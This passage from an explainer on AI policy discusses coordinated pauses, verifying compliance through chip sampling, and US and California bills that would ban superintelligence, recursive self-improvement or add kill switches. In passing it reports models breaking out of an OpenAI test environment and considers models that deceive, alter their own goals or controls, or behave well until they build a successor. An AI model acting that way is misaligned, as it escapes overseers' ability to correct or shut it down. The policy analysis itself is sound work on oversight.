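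Anthropic's conditions are demanding because they require several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. The developers would need to agree beforehand on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Agreeing on what ends it may be hardest. Conitzer's working group couldn't produce a coherent list of conditions for going ahead, even though its members were neither rivals nor governments.

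A single company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would accomplish much less than a coordinated pause, because it would mostly change which company is in front. In Conitzer's game, a lone pause makes sense if the risks add up and r is above 1, since each project that stops removes some of the danger. It makes much less sense if the danger is the same with one project as with two.

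Companies can't arrange an international pause alone, and governments disagree about whether they want one. Heads of state issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* in September 2026. The same month, at the United Nations, Trump again opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

### Checking that a rival has stopped

Anthropic compares the problem with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy a whole class of missiles. Inspectors could count those missiles, which had no other use. A training run is much easier to conceal than a missile silo, and the chips used to train a new model can also run existing models for customers. The incentive to cheat is also very strong, because anyone who continued in secret could take the lead.

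Anthropic distinguishes verifying an agreement from detecting a violation, which is a lower standard. Detection would only have to reveal that someone is cheating, while verification would also have to let an honest company prove that it is complying, preferably without showing its rivals how its models work.

Inspectors would have to check what the chips are doing in data centres that a company has declared, and find any that it hasn't. If 1% of the chip-hours in declared data centres go to forbidden research and inspectors can correctly classify any hour they choose, checking 300 random chip-hours gives them a 95% chance of finding some. But sampling can't detect research in a data centre that inspectors don't know about. To find one, a government would have to track where chips go or rely on its intelligence agencies.

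IFP's proposals cover both declared and undeclared sites. It wants CAISI and industry to lead an AI Verification Consortium, which would build prototypes, set up hardware for researchers to test them on, run prize competitions, and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. For undeclared sites, it recommends that the government monitor sales of American chips and that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power without the other country's cooperation. It also suggests that the United States use its existing talks with China to prepare verification measures jointly.

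Different agreements would require inspectors to detect different things. A total shutdown would be fairly easy to check, since an idle data centre uses much less electricity. Pacing is harder to check because the chips keep running and inspectors have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. A ban on recursive self-improvement might be hardest, because some of the research needs little computing power. Weco AI's agents, for example, improved their own code for eight days without training a frontier model, so an inspector who looked only for giant training runs would have missed them.

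An agreement could tolerate small violations of its limits on research if using the results to build a frontier model still required a giant training run. It could concentrate on detecting that run, in which many thousands of chips have to work together for weeks or months. This approach would become less reliable as training became more efficient. If training software became ten times as efficient, a run that once needed 100,000 chips would need 10,000, which are much easier to hide.

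Lack of time may be the biggest problem. Anthropic notes that the infrastructure and trust behind earlier arms control took decades to build, and adds, "We don't have that long."

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, without waiting for verification. Sanders' office announced their plan on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and the lawmakers unveiled the bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September.

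*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, counts a system as superintelligent if it shows, or could easily be modified to show, capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

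The bill also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six such traits, the first being the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. According to Roll Call, others include deceiving humans, modifying its own functions and making it easier to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, inside or outside a company.

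A bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders would stop advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases.

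Some people who build these systems support the bill. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, said the most likely outcome of the current path was an "existential catastrophe for humanity". But the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same dangers, declined to endorse the ban and called for a more measured approach. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, had already urged Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to agree on an enforceable, verifiable deal.

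The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress and has not become law. Unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" targeting only recursive self-improvement would be an important priority for the next Congress and might attract some Republican support.

### Khanna's bill and some alternatives

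Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act is closer to the skinny bill. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a summary that Khanna released in late September, before introducing the bill. The bill would outlaw recursive self-improvement and any model that alters its own main goals or the controls used to contain it and shut it down. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity.

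The agency would license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors inside every frontier developer would report directly to it. Employees who disabled safeguards, logging or kill switches would face criminal penalties, as would people who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. In Conitzer's game, the insurance would raise r for the company, because its premiums would reflect some of the damage others might suffer. But insurers would have trouble pricing disasters that have never happened, and none could pay for the worst ones.

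A milder option is to let models run until the government decides that one is too dangerous. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow or shut down such a model, and would require the companies to build the technical means to do it. It was proposed days after OpenAI disclosed the attack in which its models broke out of a test environment.

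| Proposal | What it would restrict | For how long | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Models the government considers too dangerous | As the government orders | Unveiled in July 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, systems with a precursor trait, and other advanced AI development | Permanently for superintelligence; until a new department sets rules for other advanced AI | Introduced in September 2026 |
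| Human Control Over AI Act | Recursive self-improvement, and models that change their own goals or controls | Until safeguards exist and an agency approves | Announced in September 2026 |
| California package | Self-improving AI | Temporarily | Introduced in December 2026 |

The California package is the newest. A state senator introduced it on 7 December, and it would also require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI, according to KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A state can act faster than Congress, and many frontier developers have their headquarters in California, but they could move some of the work elsewhere. Lawmakers in Britain also want to ban superintelligence, according to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

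A kill switch works only if someone notices the danger in time and the model hasn't already copied itself elsewhere. It is a good safeguard against a model that misbehaves openly, such as the ones in the OpenAI incident, but a much weaker one against a model that behaves well until it has helped build its successor. Bans avoid this problem by stopping the work beforehand, so they depend much more on how the law defines the work.

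### Ordinary work under the two bans

Reason notes that the Sanders–Casar bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. The bill relies instead on the traits, which might extend to ordinary cases.

A ban on systems that can automate AI research could cover a coding assistant that a bank uses to maintain its payment system. Frontier developers use the same assistant because it can write training code, run experiments and fix a broken cluster. If those abilities amount to the capacity to automate AI research, the bank possesses a banned system even though it has never trained a model, because the ban depends on what the assistant could do, regardless of how the bank uses it.

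The bill might also apply to a graduate student whose program trains 200 versions of a small image classifier with different settings and keeps the best one. Choosing settings is part of AI research, and the program does it automatically. The bill wouldn't apply if "automate" means doing the entire research process, but it might if the word includes doing part of the process, assuming that such a simple program counts as AI. The bill's wording doesn't make clear which meaning is intended.

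The definition of superintelligence has a similar problem. Matching human performance across a broad range of tasks is a much lower bar than surpassing it everywhere. Conitzer now finds it very hard to name concrete tasks that AI researchers are sure AI won't do soon. A prosecutor could argue that today's best models already match people across a broad range of tasks.

The sponsors may not consider this a mistake. They said in their press release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so on their account the bill would cover systems that frontier developers use today. Casar, who has expressed excitement about medical breakthroughs, has said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems. That can also be true, since a program that reads X-rays has none of the traits. But the bill probably would cover the general-purpose models that most people know as AI.

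The penalties make vague wording more serious. Reason reports that the criminal provisions cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. There is a good argument for including recklessness, since a company could otherwise avoid prosecution by never testing what its models can do. But it is fair only if people, including students choosing a learning rate, can tell what is prohibited without a lawyer.

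Khanna's ban appears narrower because it applies to something a model does. A fraud detector that retrains itself every night on the day's transactions keeps improving but never gets better at improving itself, so a sensible definition of recursive self-improvement would exclude it. The risk is that the ban would cover too little. Under Anthropic's strict definition, which requires full autonomy, a company could avoid the ban by having a manager click "approve" while an AI system designed and trained its successor. Khanna's licensing system might still cover this case, since the company would need the agency's license to train the successor anyway.

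A narrow bill could avoid most of these problems by banning frontier developers from using AI to design and train a more capable successor without a regulator's approval. The ban would not cover the bank, the student or the fraud detector. A developer could not avoid it by having a manager approve the AI's work, because the test would be whether AI did the designing. The regulator would have to decide how much design work counts, and the ban would need strong disclosure laws so that the regulator could learn what happens inside the company.

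### The least cautious developers

The most common objection to all of these measures is that careful developers would stop and careless ones wouldn't. Anthropic makes this objection even though it thinks a slowdown would probably be good if it worked. Casar acknowledges that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He replies that no other industry sets its safety rules by its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against leaving the decision to companies, but it doesn't answer the objection about foreign rivals, who wouldn't be subject to American rules either way. The bill deals with foreign rivals only by telling the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements.

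How much this objection matters depends on how far ahead the careful developers are. Suppose the leaders are six months ahead of a rival who won't slow down. If they stop completely, the rival catches up in six months. If they continue at half speed, the gap closes by half a month each month, so the lead lasts a year, during which they make six months' worth of progress. At three-quarters speed, the lead lasts two years. Pacing therefore makes a lead last longer than a pause does, but the leaders keep building more dangerous systems in the meantime.

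This is partly why IFP wants to extend the American lead, with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft of model weights, and measures to stop rivals from training their models on the outputs of American ones. A longer lead would give the United States more time to go slowly. It could also convince China that any offer to slow down is a trick to stay ahead, which would make a joint agreement harder to reach. But the same controls could make an agreement easier to verify, because a country that knows where the chips went has a better idea of where to look.

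A slowdown would also delay the benefits of better AI. IFP's version of pacing limits this loss by moving otherwise idle resources into wider use of existing models. The loss would be much greater under a long ban than under a pause of a few months, because a long ban would delay more of the discoveries that depend on a better model.

The Sanders–Casar pause would end once a new department was running and had written its rules, so it has no fixed length. Creating a cabinet department could take years, and writing the rules could take more. But a president who wanted to end the pause could have officials write weak rules in a month. Either way, the length of the pause would not depend on whether anyone had learned how to make the next generation of AI safe.
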